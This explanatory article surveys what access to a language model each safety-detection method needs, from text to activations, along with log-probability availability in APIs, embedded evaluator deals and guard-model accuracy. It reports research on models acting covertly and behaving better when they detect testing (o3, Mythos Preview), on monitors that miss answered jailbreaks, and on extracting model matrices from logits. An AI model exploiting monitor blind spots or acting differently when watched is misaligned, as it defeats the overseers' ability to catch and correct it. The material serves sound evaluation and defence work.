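# How much access to a language model each safety-detection method needs

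## What does each level of access let an observer see?

A large language model is a neural network that responds to text by writing text, one small piece at a time. Its replies are sometimes unsafe. A jailbreak, an input built to make a model comply with a request it was trained to refuse, may draw out instructions for a weapon. A model may also state falsehoods with confidence or have a flaw that its developer never noticed. There are many methods for detecting such behaviour, and they require different levels of access. Some need only the text of the replies, while others need the probabilities the model assigned to the words, the numbers inside the network, or the ability to retrain it. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model, whose trained parameters are public, can use all of these methods, but a company that rents a closed model through an API (an interface for sending requests to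 a model on somebody else's servers) often sees only the text.

*Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) defines a language model as a system that predicts the next word from the previous ones by assigning a probability to every candidate. Strictly, the candidates are tokens, which are words or parts of words. The model picks one token according to the probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

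### One token, from input to output

A user has just asked for something harmful, and the model is about to write the first token of its reply.

The model splits the input into tokens and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers, which then passes through a stack of layers. *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) describes the vector that leaves a layer as the sum of the vector that entered it, a contribution from attention (which brings in information from other tokens), and a contribution from a feed-forward network. These intermediate vectors are the activations. Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model from Meta, has 126 layers and vectors of 16,384 numbers, according to the textbook chapter *Transformers*, so the layer outputs alone come to about two million numbers per token.

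Most of the model's internal vectors never reach the output directly. The model predicts the next token from the last layer's vector at the last position and, as *A Dialectic Pipeline for Improving LLM Robustness* (2026) points out, does not use the final vectors at earlier positions. Earlier positions influence the prediction through attention, but an observer cannot recover their vectors from the output. Nor can an observer recover each layer's contribution from the last vector, because that vector is a running total of them all.

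One large matrix then converts that last vector into logits: a raw score for every token in the vocabulary, about 128,000 of them in Llama's case. A function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. If uᵢ is the logit of token i, its probability is

pᵢ = exp(uᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(uⱼ)

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. The log-probability is the natural logarithm of pᵢ. With an invented vocabulary of five tokens, the arithmetic fits in a small table.

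| Token | Logit | exp(logit) | Probability | Log-probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sure | 4 | 54.60 | 0.661 | −0.41 |
| Here | 3 | 20.09 | 0.243 | −1.41 |
| The | 2 | 7.39 | 0.089 | −2.41 |
| Sorry | −1 | 0.37 | 0.0045 | −5.41 |
| cannot | −2 | 0.14 | 0.0016 | −6.41 |

Softmax preserves the differences between logits but loses any constant added to all of them. For example, adding 10 to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, but if the logit for "Sure" is 5 higher than the logit for "Sorry", its log-probability is also 5 higher. An observer with the complete list of log-probabilities therefore has nearly as much information as one with the logits.

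The observer loses information when the API shortens the list. Many APIs return only the top-k log-probabilities, those of the k most likely tokens. With k = 3, the observer sees "Sure", "Here" and "The", which together hold 0.994 of the probability, but neither refusal word. The observer can work out that 0.006 is left over, but can't tell whether it belongs to "Sorry" and "cannot" or to "Absolutely" and "Great". The problem is worse in a real vocabulary. In *Beyond Attack Success Rate*, Park, Park and colleagues (2026) simulated an API that returns the top 20 tokens of Llama-3.1-8B during jailbreak attempts. On average, only 2–3% of the refusal tokens on their list were among those 20.

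Analysis cannot recover the missing words. *Gray-Box Hallucination Detection in LLMs with Token Identities* (Goldshtein, Grunbaum and colleagues, 2026) states the general rule that if two different situations look identical once information is removed, every deterministic detector must give them the same score. The paper's example is a list of probabilities without the token names. A model that splits its probability between "big" and "small" can then produce the same list as one that splits it between "big" and "huge", though only the first split reflects uncertainty about the facts.

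The rule applies only to a single reading, though. An observer who can ask again learns something new each time, and this lets even a text-only observer estimate probabilities. Sampling, the final step, draws one token from the distribution and discards the distribution itself. Here that token is "Sure" about two times in three. Someone who sent the same request many times would see a reply open with "Sorry" roughly once in 224 attempts, and could estimate its probability from the count.

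Operators often divide the logits by a number called the temperature before the softmax. A temperature below 1 makes likely tokens even more likely, so an observer who sees only text must sample many more replies to see an unlikely one. At a temperature of 0.5, "Sorry" appears about once in 25,000 replies. If the operator always takes the top token (greedy decoding), "Sorry" never appears, and the text would be the same whether the refusal words had logits of 1 or −50.

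### The levels in order

The levels of access start with the sampled token and work backwards from it. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, January 2026) sorts the access that outside evaluators might get into black-box, grey-box and white-box. The last column of the table below shows which category each level falls into.

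| Level | What the observer reads | In the five-token example | Charnock and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | The reply | "Sure" | Black-box |
| Text with chain of thought | The reply and the reasoning text before it | "Sure", and whatever the model wrote first | Black-box |
| Top-k log-probabilities | The k likeliest tokens and their values | "Sure", "Here", "The" | Grey-box |
| Scores for chosen tokens or a supplied text | Log-probabilities of tokens that the observer names | "Sorry" −5.41, "cannot" −6.41 | Grey-box |
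| Full logits | A score for every token in the vocabulary | All five rows | Grey-box |
| Activations | The vectors inside the layers | The vector that produced the five logits, and those before it | Grey-box if limited, white-box if full |
| Weights, gradients, fine-tuning | The parameters, and the means to change them | How the logits would move after a change to the model | White-box, except fine-tuning on custom data (grey-box) |

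Reading the chain of thought requires little access because it is ordinary text. It can still reveal a lot that the answer doesn't, such as a model's reasoning about whether to refuse.

An observer with access to scores for chosen tokens can name any token, such as "Sorry", and get its log-probability, even if it is not among the most likely tokens. The observer can also score a whole passage that someone else wrote, without having the model generate anything, by feeding in the text and adding up the log-probability of each token given the ones before it. Jurafsky and Martin describe the same procedure as a training practice called teacher forcing, in which the model always receives the correct preceding text, whatever it would have written itself.

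Programs that serve open-weight models offer several of these levels of access as settings. vLLM's *sampling params* describes a setting for how many top log-probabilities to return at each position, with −1 returning the entire vocabulary. vLLM always includes the sampled token's log-probability, so an observer with k = 3 would also see the score of "Sorry" on the rare occasion when the model sampled it. It also accepts a list of up to 128 tokens to score. SGLang's *sampling params* describes a request that scores a different list of tokens at each position of a supplied text without generating any new text. NVIDIA's *Additional Outputs* describes separate settings for returning the raw logits of the prompt and the reply.

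At the highest level of access, the observer can intervene in the model as well as read it. A gradient measures how much an output, such as the logit of "Sorry", would change after a tiny change to an input or a parameter. Fine-tuning changes many parameters by training the model further on new examples. Charnock and colleagues classify an evaluator who only supplies the examples as having grey-box access, and one who also specifies the loss function (the quantity that training is meant to reduce) as having white-box access.

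The ladder ranks access by how much of the computation an observer can see, but developers don't always grant access in that order. A developer may let customers fine-tune a closed model through an API while withholding its activations. Developers have reason to be cautious, since Charnock and colleagues warn that log-probabilities can help outsiders reverse-engineer details such as the size of a model's hidden vectors. In the Llama example, the last step derives all 128,000 logits from 16,384 numbers, so someone who collects enough logits can work out the smaller figure.

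### Where the grey begins and ends

The terms black-box, grey-box and white-box come from software testing and computer security. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) applied them to AI audits. It defines grey-box access as any limited view of a model's inner workings, which can include sampling probabilities, input embeddings or the activations of inner neurons. It adds a category called "de facto white-box" access, in which the auditor can run any procedure on the model, including fine-tuning and computing gradients, but can't copy the parameters, so full analysis doesn't strictly require handing over the weights. It also distinguishes "outside-the-box" access to documentation, source code, training data and the developer's own test results, which querying the model can't provide. *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*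 (Tlaie and Farrell, 2025) treats grey-box access as a continuum. It places the search for inputs that make a model fail at the end nearest black-box access, and before-and-after comparisons of a fine-tuned model at the end nearest white-box access.

People who build detectors for hallucinations (fluent but false output) tend to define grey-box access more narrowly. Goldshtein and colleagues include the probabilities of output tokens but exclude hidden states. *Spectral Geometry for Deep Learning* (2026) uses the same definition and classifies even logits from intermediate layers as white-box. *Low-Cost Black-Box Detection of LLM Hallucinations via Dynamical System Prediction* (2026) also uses this definition, and adds that white-box methods are usually feasible only for someone who hosts the model. *Mycelium* (2026) has no grey-box category. Its black-box detectors work on text, and it classifies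 anything that uses the generating model's own uncertainty as white-box.

Most of these authors would classify a detector that reads token probabilities as grey-box, but *Mycelium* classifies it as white-box. A detector that reads a few activations is grey-box under the definition of Casper and colleagues but white-box under Goldshtein's. Charnock and colleagues are not entirely consistent, since they list logits under grey-box access but include full access to logits only in the highest of their three recommended packages. A claim that a method "works with grey-box access" is therefore of little use to a prospective user unless it specifies which signal the method needs, such as top-k log-probabilities, full logits or activations.

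### How to read a detector's score

Most detectors give each case a score, which is higher for more suspicious cases, and someone has to choose a threshold above which a case is flagged. Suppose a detector scores three jailbroken replies at 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and four harmless ones at 0.8, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1.

The false-positive rate is the share of harmless replies that score above the threshold. With the threshold at 0.6, the detector catches two of the three jailbreaks and flags one of the four harmless replies, a false-positive rate of 25%. Lowering the threshold to 0.35 catches all three jailbreaks but flags two of the four harmless replies, raising the false-positive rate to 50%.

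AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) summarizes performance across all thresholds. It equals the chance that a random bad case scores higher than a random good one. For example, if there are three bad replies and four good ones, there are twelve pairs to compare. If the bad reply at 0.9 scores higher than all four good replies, the one at 0.7 higher than three and the one at 0.4 higher than two, the AUROC is 9/12, or 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

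Two detectors with the same AUROC can perform very differently in use. Suppose another detector scores the jailbreaks at 0.9, 0.8 and 0.25, and the harmless replies at 0.7, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. It also scores the jailbreak higher in nine of the twelve pairs. But with a threshold of 0.75 it catches two jailbreaks with no false alarms, whereas the original detector can catch only one without raising any. Anyone who can tolerate few false alarms should look for the detection rate at a low false-positive rate, and treat the AUROC as a rough guide.

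A false-positive rate also depends on which harmless cases the tester chose. Park and colleagues built a rule that halts a reply if no signs of refusal appear in the first five tokens. The rule raised no false alarms on plain harmless questions, but it halted 46% of replies to harmless requests that they had put in the same format as the jailbreaks.

### Audits and deployment-time monitoring

How many false alarms are tolerable depends on whether a method is used for auditing or for deployment-time monitoring. An audit examines a model, usually before or outside live use, to find out what it can do or tends to do. Casper and colleagues describe AI audits as structured evaluations of how well models and methods meet specific criteria. An audit ends in a judgment about the model, which may inform a decision on whether to release it. Deployment-time monitoring checks inputs, outputs or internal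 states while the model serves users. It produces a judgment about one conversation, which may then be stopped.

An auditor chooses the inputs and can take time over them. Charnock and colleagues report that the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. In that time an auditor can send one prompt hundreds of times, or go back and score a different text. A monitor gets whatever users send, normally sees each exchange once, and has to finish before the reply does harm. Counting 224 replies to find one "Sorry" is therefore reasonable in an audit but not feasible on live traffic.

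Volume also affects how low a monitor's false-positive rate needs to be. The main experiment of Park and colleagues comprised 720 replies to harmful prompts, 435 of which were failed jailbreaks. A false-positive rate of 1% on those 435 would leave about four transcripts for a person to review. If a service had a million conversations a day, 100 of them successful jailbreaks, a monitor that caught 90% of the jailbreaks at the same false-positive rate would raise 90 correct alarms and about 10,000 false ones. Fewer than one alarm in a hundred would be real. To reduce the false alarms to about 100 a day, the operator would need a false-positive rate of 0.01%. Auditors usually worry more about missing a dangerous capability, because a release decision may rest on their finding.

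Both open-weight and closed models can be monitored during deployment. A company that runs an open-weight model on its own servers can read the full logits and activations of every live conversation, if it is willing to pay for the computation. The developer of a closed model can do the same with its own traffic. Park and colleagues come close to treating open-weight auditing and deployment-time monitoring as alternatives when they present their logit measure as a tool for "open-weight model auditing rather than a universal deployment-time detector". Their measure is limited because ordinary top-k outputs leave out the tokens it needs, which affects anyone who has to rely on those outputs. This may include a firm that rents Llama through another company's API, even though the weights are free to download.

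## Who gets which level of access in practice?

Access depends mostly on who runs the model. Whoever runs it can read everything from the weights to the final text, and decides how much of that to share. Developers run their own closed models, sometimes with a cloud partner. Anyone with enough hardware can run an open-weight model, but often a hosting company runs it and sells access to people who lack the hardware.

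### Developers and hosting companies

The developer of a closed model has full access to its own traffic, as well as the training data, the checkpoints (copies of the model saved during training) and the transcripts of the model's attempts at training tasks. Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, accepts that developers have far more context for investigating their own training runs than an outsider could feasibly build up.

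A developer can have all this access and still not use it. Developers now run AI agents inside their own companies, and monika_j and Hobbhahn (2026) write in *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* that AI monitors, often built from the developer's own internal models, have become the main oversight of those agents. They want an outsider to check first whether the monitors cover every internal setting where agents run, and then whether the monitors would catch an agent that went rogue.

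A company that hosts an open-weight model can examine its own traffic as closely as the developer can, for example by attaching a probe (a small classifier that reads a property such as lying from the activations) to live conversations. It lacks the training data, the earlier checkpoints and the developer's own test results, unless the developer has published them. The host also controls what its customers see. Serving software such as vLLM can return log-probabilities for the whole vocabulary, but customers get them only if the host makes that setting available.

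### What an API customer can get

Most hosts don't expose log-probabilities. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, tested this on OpenRouter, a gateway to more than 500 models from over 60 providers. In late 2025 they sent the single letter "x" to all 813 endpoints (an endpoint is one model served by one provider), and 710 answered. When they repeated the request and asked for log-probabilities, 164 of the 710 (23%) returned them. Fireworks AI and Azure gave log-probabilities for the 5 most likely tokens at each position, xAI for 8, and the other providers for 20.

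The 23% is a share of the endpoints on sale, so it is weak evidence of how much real traffic comes with log-probabilities. A customer who is free to choose a model can pick from the Qwen, Gemma, Llama, DeepSeek and Mistral families, which were all among the 164 endpoints. But these endpoints return log-probabilities for only a short list of tokens. Park and colleagues found almost no refusal words among the top 20 tokens during jailbreak attempts, and a list of the top 5 would contain no more than that.

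Customers who need a particular closed model have less choice. Hsiao (2026), in *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge*, tabulated what recent closed models return.

| Model | Release | Log-probabilities | Most tokens per position |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | August 2024 | Yes | 20 |
| o1 | December 2024 | No | – |
| GPT-4.1 | April 2025 | Yes | 20 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | No | – |
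| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | Depends on configuration | 5 |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | Depends on configuration | 5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | June 2025 | Yes | 20 |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | November 2025 | No | – |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | February 2026 | No | – |
| All Claude models | – | No | – |

Hsiao interprets this as a steady narrowing of access. That fits Google, which stopped returning log-probabilities with Gemini 3.0 Pro (Hsiao's main text puts the change at 3.1 Pro, but the table and appendix agree on 3.0). OpenAI has been less consistent. It returned no log-probabilities for o1, log-probabilities for 20 tokens with GPT-4.1, none for GPT-5, and log-probabilities for a few tokens with GPT-5.2.

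"Depends on configuration" is vague, and users report conflicting results. In *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, one user found that GPT-5.1 returned up to five alternatives per position. GPT-5.2, GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.4 returned the log-probability of the sampled token, but failed with a generic server error when the user asked for two or more alternatives. Another user later got 20 alternatives from GPT-5.4, which contradicts Hsiao's limit of five, but the same request to GPT-5.4-mini failed. The users ran their tests on different days, so both reports may have been right at the time.

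Access also depends on the reasoning setting. The requests that users posted in detail had reasoning switched off, and one user quotes an error message for earlier GPT-5 models: "logprobs are not supported with reasoning models." A customer may therefore have to choose between a model that reasons before it answers and one whose probabilities are visible. Access can also depend on the route. Chauvin and colleagues noticed that, on one afternoon in September 2025, OpenAI began to require at least 16 tokens of output from GPT-4.1 for requests sent through OpenRouter, but not for those sent through OpenAI's own API.

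Anyone planning a monitor that relies on log-probabilities should test the exact model, provider and settings first, and keep testing, because support can disappear without notice. Several methods need log-probabilities for text that the customer supplies, but the surveys by Hsiao and by Chauvin and colleagues covered only tokens that the model generates.

Access to reasoning text follows a similar pattern. By the middle of 2025, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were giving API customers summaries of their newest models' reasoning instead of the raw chain of thought. One request in the OpenAI forum thread is for "encrypted" reasoning content, which a customer can store and send back but can't read. An open-weight model's chain of thought is ordinary output, so a host can return all of it. This difference matters for monitoring because a summary can leave out the only sentence that reveals misbehavior.

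### Why providers hold back

The most likely motive is to stop others from copying the model. Chauvin and colleagues cite two 2024 papers: *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information* (Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta) and *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini and colleagues). Between them, the researchers used log-probabilities to work out the size of a closed model's hidden vectors and to recover its final matrix.

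The attack relies on the last step of the computation, in which the final matrix W turns the last hidden vector h into the list of logits u:

u = Wh

An attacker can find the size of the hidden vector h by collecting lists of logits until each new list is a weighted sum of earlier ones. The number of independent lists is the size of h. If h had only two numbers, for example, every list would be a mixture of the same two columns of W, so any third list would be a weighted sum of two independent ones. The attacker can also recover W from these lists, up to an unknown change of coordinates. Both steps require complete lists of logits or some way to rebuild them, such as an API that lets customers add a bias to chosen tokens.

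This leak is limited on its own. For a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B, the final matrix holds about 2.1 billion numbers, or half a percent of the parameters. The larger worry is probably that someone will train a rival model on the outputs. In the five-token example, a rival that sees only text learns that the model wrote "Sure", but if it also sees the probabilities, it can learn more from each example, such as that "Here" was a little over a third as likely and "Sorry" was very unlikely. Raw reasoning text also gives a rival more to learn from, because it shows how the model reached its answer. Withholding the probabilities and reasoning slows copying but doesn't prevent it, because the rival can still train on the replies.

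Log-probabilities can also reveal prompts that other people wrote. Chauvin and colleagues cite work from 2023 that used log-probabilities to reconstruct a prompt from the model's output. This would concern any business whose product depends on keeping its prompt secret.

These reasons apply to an anonymous paying customer, but much less to an evaluator who works under contract on the developer's premises. Two large developers began trying this kind of on-site evaluation in the autumn of 2026.

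### Evaluators inside the companies

Outside evaluators had often received only the final checkpoint, shortly before public release, according to Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). But in September 2026, several frontier companies committed to giving outsiders employee-like access to training, evaluation and deployment, as Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) reports.

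Anthropic acted first, announcing on October 15 in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had started to give such access to a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models. The team's six members use company equipment, workspace and internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes but can require the removal of some sensitive information. Anthropic says it can't publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive. Evaluators are supposed to review that material on the public's behalf and report reasoned conclusions.

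The first results came three weeks later, in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The report assessed how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research and did not look for unsafe replies, but it shows how the terms work. METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it aimed to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted evidence and whether METR's findings depended on it. METR also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers know roughly how much they are taking on trust.

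OpenAI followed on November 16 with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which announced agreements with four organisations. OpenAI bases each organisation's access on what its evaluation needs. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes most of the terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, and Transluce adds its own terms in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

| Assessor | What it assesses | Agreed access |
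|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would notice | Selected models and checkpoints, relevant training data, evaluation results, monitoring systems and flagged behaviour |
| Goodfire | A training run, which it helps to monitor and debug | Model internals |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run (training by reward) | Samples from checkpoints, transcripts from training and tests, monitoring records |
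| Transluce | How well OpenAI's internal alignment evaluations capture behaviour such as deception | Six weeks on site reviewing those evaluations |

Only Goodfire's entry mentions the model's internals. The other evaluators mostly get more material to read: unreleased checkpoints, training transcripts, and the logs of OpenAI's own monitors. The ladder of access doesn't measure this breadth, which may matter more than how deeply an evaluator can inspect one model. An evaluator with only text from every checkpoint might be able to tell what happened halfway through training, which can't be learned from the activations of the finished model alone.

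Apollo's deal with OpenAI limits what Apollo can publish. According to Apollo's account, quoted by Mowshowitz, OpenAI may ask for redactions of confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what OpenAI employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls the right to explain such limits an essential part of the deal, which covers six people for four months.

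Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had said that outside researchers would get "employee level" access, but many safety researchers told NPR that the programme was far more restrictive (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of assessors but agrees that OpenAI has not met its pledge. By December 4, Apollo had said that OpenAI had narrowed the pilot, and researchers at a group called Nightingale had warned that Apollo might be unable to reach a definitive finding, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026).

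### Is deeper access worth the trouble?

Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (May 2026), written with AVERI, an institute for AI verification, makes the case for going beyond text. The concern is that a model may pick up signs that it is being tested (evaluation awareness) and behave better than it would in real use. A clean result from a text-only test is therefore weak evidence, and becomes weaker as models get better at spotting tests.

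Apollo's researchers, working with OpenAI, found that the belief that a test is under way changes behaviour, at least in the model o3. When they removed reasoning about being tested from the model's chain of thought, the rate of covert actions rose from 13.2% to 24.2%, and when they inserted such reasoning, the rate fell from 24.5% to 18.6%. An ordinary API customer could not run this experiment, because it requires editing the model's reasoning before the model continues.

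That result supports giving evaluators access to raw, editable reasoning, but it doesn't by itself show that they need activations. To argue that they do, Apollo relies on Anthropic's tests of its Mythos Preview model. The model's written reasoning mentioned being tested in 0.8% of cases, while tools that read its activations found signs of such awareness in 6.5%. Nobody has an independent record of whether the model recognized that it was being tested, so the second figure depends on the tools' accuracy. Still, the gap is large, and an evaluator who sees only text can't check it.

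Apollo wants outside evaluators to have, at minimum, raw chain of thought, fine-tuning, activations, and versions of the model with fewer safety measures. If a developer suppresses the internal signs of evaluation awareness in its own tests, Apollo wants outsiders to be able to do the same. In general, it thinks outsiders should get whatever access the developer's own evaluators used, unless the developer can show that they don't need it. Apollo makes money from evaluations, so it has an interest in how much access evaluators get. But the principle is hard to fault, because a developer that needed activations to reach a conclusion can hardly expect someone else to verify it from text.

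More than 100 researchers and organisation leaders, among them Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, signed a broader set of demands, AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). They ask for access equal to that of a company's own highly privileged employees, with exceptions for customers' data. The other four conditions concern everything around the access:

- Evaluators should be independent, with full editorial control, no other significant business with the company, and no payment that depends on their findings.
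- Companies should embed several organisations with different expertise, and let them say where they disagree.
- Evaluators should be open about their methods, findings and terms. The company may redact only through a time-limited process, and only to protect intellectual property, customers, privacy, security or public safety.
- The company should not be able to retaliate, whether through lawsuits or through funding.

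Goodfire's role fits this list least well, because its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz compares the arrangement to contract work. The redaction condition may also be weaker than it looks. Anthropic could probably justify its cuts to METR's report as protection of intellectual property, so a company could meet the condition and still withhold most of the best evidence from the public.

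*In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (Brookings, 2026), which appeared six days after the letter, raises a version of this worry in its title and discusses how to make the results of such access useful. An evaluator who reads every activation and finds nothing has shown very little unless the same method catches models with known flaws. EconoTimes reports that Irene Solaiman, policy chief of the AI company Hugging Face, said expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access. The objection doesn't count against deeper access, though, because an evaluator can't validate a probe without access to the model's activations.

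### What European law requires

European law leaves much of this to negotiation. Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires providers of the most powerful general-purpose models, those with "systemic risk", to carry out state-of-the-art evaluations. Companies can show that they comply by signing a voluntary Code of Practice, which gives the details. Apollo Research interprets the Code's "adequate access" for in-house evaluators as including chain of thought, plus activations, gradients and logits "as appropriate". Apollo wants guidelines to define state-of-the-art access for external evaluators too.

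The qualifier lets a provider argue that logits were not appropriate for a given test, and an outside evaluator would have little basis for disputing that. The European Commission is in a stronger position because Article 92 of the Act lets it request access to a model through an API or other technical means, including source code, and appoint independent experts to evaluate the model.

### Open weights turn the problem around

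Nobody has to negotiate for access to an open-weight model, and anyone who audits one can publish the results without redactions. But the developer can't see the conversations people have with copies run by others, or recall those copies if a flaw turns up later. The developer of a closed model can scan every conversation and close the account of a user who is building a weapon.

Even finding out where those copies run is difficult. In *Echoes within the Reasoning*, Lu, Li and colleagues (2026) propose a watermark to help a developer check whether a company is selling its model in breach of the licence. Before release, the developer trains the model so that its hidden vectors at certain points in the reasoning (the digits, in mathematics problems) line up with a secret pattern, which slightly shifts the output probabilities. The developer later sends ordinary questions to the suspect's API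 and looks for this shift in the top-k log-probabilities. The developer has only the access that any other API customer has, and Lu and colleagues concede that the check is infeasible if the API returns only text. A successful check would identify the model but would not show what its users do with it.

Public audits have a related gap, because they cover only the file that the auditor downloaded. A host may compress that model, fine-tune it or put its own instructions before every request, so customers can't assume that the audited model is the one answering them. Chauvin and colleagues used log-probabilities to monitor 189 endpoints for unannounced changes. They suspected 37 changes, 34 of which affected open-weight models. This doesn't show that hosts of open-weight models are less reliable than closed developers, because most of the monitored endpoints served open-weight models. When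 the researchers asked four providers about suspected changes, two did not reply and two declined to give details.

A host can monitor its own traffic, but when someone runs the model on a private machine, only the user can monitor it.

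## What can be detected from text alone?

Someone who can see only a model's text can still have a second language model read it, and most monitoring works this way. The observer may have full access to the second model, which can be an open-weight model on their own server.

### How a guard model labels a conversation

A guard model is a language model trained to label text as safe or unsafe. *HaloGuard 2.0* (Lenin, Sangameswaran and S, 2026) states that most commercial services now use one guard model to screen requests and another to screen replies.

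The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), by the Qwen team at Alibaba, describes a typical procedure. The operator gives the guard one prompt containing the task, a safety policy with a list of categories (such as violence or self-harm), the conversation, and the answer format. The guard then outputs "safe", "controversial" or "unsafe" and a category. When classifying a reply, it also labels the reply as a refusal or not. The operator can read the probability the guard assigned to "unsafe" and use it as a score with an adjustable threshold.

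The "controversial" label is for cases on which reasonable policies differ. The Qwen team found them by training pairs of models on different mixes of safe and unsafe examples and applying the label wherever a pair's classifications differed. An operator can treat these cases as unsafe (strict mode) or safe (loose mode).

Most guards classify a reply only when it is complete, by which time the user may have read it. HaloGuard 2.0, released in November 2026, instead estimates after every token the probability that the reply so far is unsafe. It flags the reply when the estimate is at least 0.975 after one token or at least 0.70 after two tokens in a row, and the service can then cut the reply off.

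### How accurate are guards?

Developers usually report an F1 score, which combines precision P (the share of flagged cases that really are harmful) with recall R (the share of harmful cases that the guard flags):

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

A guard that flags 60 of 100 harmful replies and 5 harmless ones has a precision of 0.92, a recall of 0.60 and an F1 of 0.73, usually reported as 73. The Qwen team compared these open guards on English benchmarks in 2025.

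| Guard | Average F1, requests | Average F1, replies |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 79.4 | 70.7 |
| Llama Guard 4 12B | 75.9 | 67.5 |
| ShieldGemma 27B | 70.0 | 65.9 |
| NemoGuard 8B | 82.9 | 78.1 |
| WildGuard 7B | 85.8 | 79.9 |
| PolyGuard-Qwen 7B | 87.0 | 74.0 |
| Qwen3Guard 4B | 89.3 | 83.7 |

The 89.3 overstates the score an operator would get, because the Qwen team used the better mode's score on each benchmark, while an operator has to pick one mode. Qwen3Guard 4B averages about 86 on requests in either mode alone, roughly level with WildGuard and below PolyGuard. The choice of mode hardly affects its scores on replies.

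Accuracy has not improved much since. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) reports the best overall F1, 84.9, for its own LLaDA-Guard, but WildGuard, from 2024, is less than 0.1 points behind. Guards have mainly become smaller and faster. HaloGuard 2.0 scores 83.6 on replies with only 0.8 billion parameters, and *GLiGuard* (2026) reports that a small classifier came within 1.7 points of the best guard on requests. The benchmarks may partly limit scores, since the Qwen team points out that datasets follow conflicting safety policies, so no guard can agree with all of them.

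F1 also doesn't show whether a guard's errors are mostly missed harm or false alarms. In *RealGuard* (2026), Llama Guard 3 and 4 caught only 54% and 53% of harmful replies. *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (2026) reports that on one clean test set, Llama Guard 3 8B missed 43% of harmful cases but flagged only 2% of harmless ones. That could suit an operator who can't tolerate false alarms, provided the guard catches the harmful cases that matter.

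A reply guard may score well without using the reply. Lenin and colleagues tested an early version of HaloGuard 2.0 on pairs in which the same request had one safe and one unsafe reply. It classified both correctly in only 13.9% of pairs. In its training data, 98% of the unsafe replies were harmful from the first token, so it could do well by classifying the request alone. The researchers trained it further on 106,043 replies built around its mistakes, then averaged the new weights with the old ones. About half of the unsafe replies in the added data turned harmful partway through. F1 rose from 72.8 to 83.6, with 38% fewer false positives.

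### Guards mostly catch what the model would refuse

Catching a request the model would have refused anyway adds little protection. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (Karne, 2026) therefore measured recall separately on the requests a model answers.

Karne took 647 harmful requests from three public benchmarks and prepared three versions of each: indirect (the aim is implied), direct (the aim is stated) and blunt. Two language models and two people checked that the intent stayed the same. Karne sent every version eight times to Gemma-4-31B, an open-weight model from Google, and counted a version as answered if the model complied at least once. Gemma answered 12 of the 647 blunt versions, 71 of the direct ones and 340 of the indirect ones.

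To check whether the softer requests were just milder ones that the model was right to answer, Karne had two automated graders judge the answers against the original request. Both graders found at least one harmful answer for 297 (86%) of the 344 requests that Gemma refused when worded bluntly but answered when worded more softly.

Karne tested four text guards, which received only the request, and three monitors that read Gemma's activations. Each used a threshold that flagged 1% of 10,000 ordinary prompts. In the table below, the middle columns cover the indirect wording, and the last column shows how many of the 344 requests the model answered in a wording that the guard or monitor did not flag.

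| Monitor | Caught, of requests Gemma refused | Caught, of requests Gemma answered | Missed, of the 344 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 26% | 4% | 321 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 55% | 26% | 245 |
| WildGuard | 63% | 47% | 177 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard 120B | 63% | 55% | 153 |
| Linear probe | 67% | 21% | 270 |
| Attention probe | 71% | 22% | 259 |
| Latent Guard | 66% | 24% | 261 |

Every monitor did worse on the requests that Gemma answered. The attention probe had an AUROC of 0.92 on indirect requests but caught only 22% of the ones Gemma answered, so a high AUROC didn't mean that it caught most of them. Deeper access didn't help here, since all three activation monitors missed more of the 344 answered requests than three of the four text guards did.

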